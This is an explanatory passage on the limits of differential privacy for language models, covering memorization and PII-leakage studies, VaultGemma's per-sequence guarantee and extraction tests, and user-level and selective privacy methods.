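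Models memorize a secret more strongly when it is repeated. In a translation model trained without differential privacy on 100,000 sentence pairs, one planted pair reached an exposure of about 10, meaning that only about one alternative in a thousand ranked as high, and four copies were enough for full memorization. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, the Google model that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, which had trained on over a billion word sequences. Planted phrases that occurred only a few times showed no measurable memorization, but 10,000 copies raised exposure to 10.

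### Alice's divorce

Information that people share in messages spreads across records, and no unit of text is sure to contain a whole secret. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks who will have custody of the children, and later tells Charlie the news in a separate chat.

Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves Bob's question and his message to Charlie, and deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves the message to Charlie. A user-level guarantee makes the real model behave much like one trained without Alice's messages, so if that model could reveal the divorce, the guarantee allows the real one to reveal it too.

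The table applies the argument to the units a developer might choose.

| Privacy unit | What it covers | What it leaves in the data |
|---|---|---|
| One word | One word of one message | The rest of the message |
| One sequence of fixed length | The mentions that fall within one stretch of text | Mentions anywhere else |
| One conversation | Alice's chat with Bob, including his replies | Bob's message to Charlie |
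| One user | Everything Alice wrote | Everything Bob wrote |
| Everyone who knows | The whole secret | Nothing, if the list of people is complete |

The privacy loss is tolerable when only a few people share a secret. With user-level ε = 1, removing Alice, Bob and Charlie together gives ε = 3, so the probability of any output can change by a factor of up to about 20. But Brown and colleagues argue that there is no number of people beyond which a shared fact stops being private. More than 300 journalists exchanged messages about the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before publishing anything. A hundred employees may know the company credit card number. At ε = 1 per person, the factor for 300 people is e^300, which is too large to give any meaningful protection.

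A secret can belong to someone who wrote none of the text. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found that an employee had sent a colleague his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. She had written nothing in the collection, so no protected record was hers. Treating all of her husband's emails as one record would protect the number as long as nobody else repeated it.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that none of this contradicts the mathematics. Differential privacy protects people to the extent that withholding their own data would, which is close to what they expect when the data is a search history or a file of passwords. Brown and colleagues also note that real leakage is often well below what ε allows. They object to calling the result a privacy-preserving language model, because a reader will take that to mean the model won't reveal Alice's divorce.

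### By whom and about whom

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) tested the same distinction in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. Differential privacy hides who contributed a text, but not necessarily whom the text is about. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on European human rights cases, Enron emails and reviews of doctors and clinics, with and without DP-SGD at ε = 8 per record. They generated about 4 million tokens from each model without a prompt and used software to mark names, addresses and other identifying details. They then discarded every detail that the public GPT-2 also produced in a sample of 13 million tokens.

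The table is for the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. "Found" is the share of all personal details in the training data that appeared in the output, and "real" is the share of details in the output that came from the training data.

| Training text | Found, no privacy | Found, ε = 8 | Real, no privacy | Real, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% | 29.6% | 2.9% |
| Emails | 7.2% | 2.3% | 35.4% | 11.6% |
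| Reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Private training cut leakage nearly eightfold on court cases, but only by half on reviews. It also made the output less useful to an attacker, because the private model trained on court cases produced about 33 details that were not in the data for each real one, and the attacker has no easy way to tell them apart. Details many tokens long did not leak.

Some of the matches are probably coincidences. A model tuned on court cases generates names typical of such cases, and a few will belong to real applicants. Subtracting the public GPT-2's output would not remove these matches, because that model rarely generates text like court cases. The 3% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what this attack recovered from the private data.

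The number of repetitions predicted leakage well. In models trained without differential privacy, a detail that occurred twice as often in the training data appeared about twice as often in the output. DP-SGD reduced leakage about tenfold at each number of repetitions. Lukas and colleagues point out that a home address shared within a group of coworkers is repeated without being public, and that nobody usually knows in advance how large such groups are.

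### One sequence of VaultGemma

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, and what it protects depends on how the developers built the sequences.

VaultGemma's developers drew documents from many sources and took more from the better ones, so the same document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. They then packed the documents into sequences of equal length, combining short documents and splitting long ones. *VaultGemma* notes that copies of a sequence count as separate units. A 200-token email that occurs once therefore has the full guarantee. A 5,000-token article fills about five sequences, so the guarantee for the whole article is weaker even if the developers drew it only once.

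Suppose a phone number occurs in k training sequences, and a model trained without any of them would produce it in response to some prompt with probability one in a million. The group privacy rule limits how much training on those k sequences can raise that probability.

| Sequences with the number | ε | Factor | δ | Probability at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 in a million |
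| 2 | 4 | 55 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,026 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | no limit |

A secret number that appears in one sequence stays about as hard to extract as before. If it appears in five, it could come up once in 45 attempts, and with seven the model may reproduce it every time. From 13 sequences on, δ exceeds 1, so the rule no longer limits the chance of extraction, whatever the starting probability.

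These limits are pessimistic. Arun Ganesh's tighter analysis of groups in DP-SGD would lower them, because five sequences that each have a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given step almost never enter the same step. *VaultGemma* states a guarantee only for a single sequence.

### Two tests of VaultGemma

Google prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages, drawn evenly across the different sources, and compared its output with the next 50 tokens. A full match counted as exact memorization, and a continuation within 10% of the original counted as approximate. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages. VaultGemma reproduced none, even approximately, so its rate for passages chosen this way is probably below about 3 in a million.

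In 2026 Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, objected that most passages drawn in this way occur about once, and language models rarely memorize those. They chose passages that a model was likely to have memorized, using a benchmark built from the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. Each 100-token passage occurred at least five times in the Pile, its first 50 tokens always had the same continuation, and the continuation was not a simple repetition. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained.

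| Model | Parameters | Reproduced exactly | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the passages word for word, 30% fewer than Gemma 2. When Diwan and colleagues let each model try five times with some randomness, the share completed rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2. With continuations of 75 tokens, VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3% of the passages exactly.

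Both results are compatible with ε = 2 per sequence. The guarantee strictly limits how far one sequence can raise the probability of its own text, and Google's test found no sign that any sequence had raised it. Text that appears on hundreds of web pages falls outside that limit. DP-SGD treats a widely copied software licence as a common pattern, like the plural "s", so clipping and noise do little to prevent a model from learning it. The harm depends on what the repeated text contains, which DP-SGD does not take into account.

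Google's sampling should occasionally have drawn these much-copied passages, since each copy adds a chance of being drawn. None turned up in a million draws, which suggests that such passages are a very small part of the training data. This is plausible for a benchmark of 15,000 passages picked out of 800 gigabytes.

The study by Diwan and colleagues is limited because they had no access to VaultGemma's training data, and nobody outside Google knows how often, or whether, each passage occurs in it. They also did not test the models on comparable passages written after training, which would have shown how many continuations a model can work out without having seen them. Still, some passages must have been in the training data. In one case, VaultGemma completed a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string of characters whose second half no model could deduce from the first.

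The comparison also does not isolate the effect of privacy. Gemma 2 is twice as large, and larger models memorize more. Llama was trained on different text.

Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers matched real people whose details were on the web. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorization. They tested no other model for comparison, and details from a public web page may well have been in the training data many times.

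### Removing the copies

Removing repeated text before training should reduce leakage. Lukas and colleagues found that leakage rose in proportion to the number of copies, and they cite an earlier study by Nikhil Kandpal and co-workers in which it rose even faster for models trained from scratch. With fewer copies, the stated guarantee would also describe a larger share of the text.

VaultGemma's developers repeated some documents so that the model would learn more from good sources, and removing the copies would lose that benefit. Counting all copies of a document as one unit would keep the repeats, but by the general rule, a document drawn seven times would then need an ε of about 0.29 per copy to have a total ε of 2.

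Software that looks for copies compares wording, so it can miss a secret that people pass on in their own words, as they usually do. When Bob passes Alice's secret to Charlie, his message shares perhaps one word with hers. Brown and colleagues make the same point about the Panama Papers, where a year of emails on one investigation might contain hardly any duplicates.

### Protecting whole people

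User-level privacy covers repetition by one person, which record-level privacy does not. Northeastern University's *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* describes attacks that use a few samples of a person's text to determine whether that person's writing was in the fine-tuning data. The samples need not be ones used in training, and on some datasets the attacks succeeded almost every time.

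McMahan and colleagues trained a small LSTM with user-level privacy in 2017. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (2024), Charles, Ganesh and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer with 350 million parameters under user-level privacy, on 136 million Stack Overflow posts by 342,477 users and on 708,241 news articles. They compared the same two approaches as Chua and colleagues. Example-level sampling keeps at most G examples per user and converts an example-level guarantee into a user-level one. User-level sampling averages up to G of a user's gradients and clips the average.

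Example-level sampling became practical only with the tighter analysis of group privacy in DP-SGD. In an illustration by Charles and colleagues, with 2,000 steps and a 1% chance of including an example in each step, this analysis gave an ε that grew almost in proportion to the group size G. The general rule for group privacy gave far larger values, and at low noise it gave no finite value.

User-level sampling works better when a person's writing is varied. If 16 of a user's gradients have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about ¼, so the clipping norm and the noise can be a quarter as large. If all 16 point the same way, the average still has length 1 and the method has no such advantage.

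On Stack Overflow, user-level sampling did at least as well as example-level sampling in every setting. On the news articles it did better in many settings, especially with a small ε or a large computing budget. Both methods gave better models than no fine-tuning. Adding users to each step usually helped more than using more text from each user. Earlier federated experiments had used 1,000 users with 256 examples each. With the same amount of computation, Charles and colleagues got a lower loss from 4,096 users with 64 examples each.

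Capping each person's contribution discards data, but without a cap, a few prolific users force the developer to add large amounts of noise for everybody, as Ganesh and Charles (2025) explain in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*. For example-level sampling, the best cap was close to the median number of examples per user, 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on the news data. In the Enron data that Chua and colleagues used, half of the senders had at most two emails. Keeping five emails per sender gave the best results at ε = 1 and ε = 3, while keeping ten was best at ε = 8, where the model could tolerate the extra noise. Keeping the longest emails worked best. For user-level clipping, the best choice was to join all of a person's text and take a random stretch of it.

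The ε values in these results should be read with the usual caution, because Charles and colleagues shuffled the data but calculated ε for random sampling. They warn against using figures calculated this way for models trained on sensitive data. For the news articles, they also assumed ten times as many users as the dataset had.

Deciding who counts as a user is harder. The news dataset has no personal accounts, so its "users" are 8,759 websites, and a person whose arrest ten newspapers reported is not counted as a user. In a second experiment, on book summaries, Chua and colleagues used whole books as units because the dataset did not list the authors. Text collected from the web often has no reliable author, so a user-level version of VaultGemma would need different data. Even with accounts, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that user-level sampling requires developers to carry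 user identities through the whole data pipeline, form batches by person and change the clipping code. Limiting each person's examples in advance and then running ordinary DP-SGD needs none of these changes. That is a good reason for a small team to choose this method, although it often gives a worse model.

All of this protects Alice from what Alice wrote. Bob's message to Charlie belongs to Bob.

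### Protecting only the secrets

A developer could also make the secret itself the unit of protection. Brown and colleagues describe the ideal as a model that hardly changes when any one piece of private information is removed from all the texts that contain it. Meeting this definition would require finding every one of those texts, whereas differential privacy is attractive because nobody has to judge which data is sensitive.

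Shi and colleagues proposed selective differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that protects only the sensitive tokens. Two datasets count as adjacent if they differ only in those tokens, so the protection depends on how accurately a filter marks them.

Filters for names and numbers miss some of them. Lukas and colleagues cite a test on clinical notes in which software found 97% of names and 80% of care unit numbers. Missing 3% of names would leave 3,000 unprotected in a collection of 100,000. Deleting what the filter finds also makes the model worse. When Lukas and colleagues blanked out all marked details in the court cases, the model's perplexity rose about as much as it did with DP-SGD at ε = 8.

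Secrets in ordinary prose are even harder to filter. A filter might catch "divorce" in Alice's message but miss Bob's question about custody, which contains no name or sensitive number and suggests a separation only to a reader who knows that custody disputes usually follow one. People also spell out phone numbers in words, or write "she" for somebody they named a week earlier. Filtering is still useful alongside noise because it removes well-formatted secrets, such as card numbers, that repetition would otherwise expose. VaultGemma's developers filtered out certain personal information before training.

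Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train shared language models only on text that its writers meant for the public. A model could then learn from someone's private messages on that person's device and for their use alone, so a leak would reveal nothing new. They concede that it is hard to tell which text was meant for the public. The proposal would rule out Google's keyboard models, which learn from what millions of people type in private.
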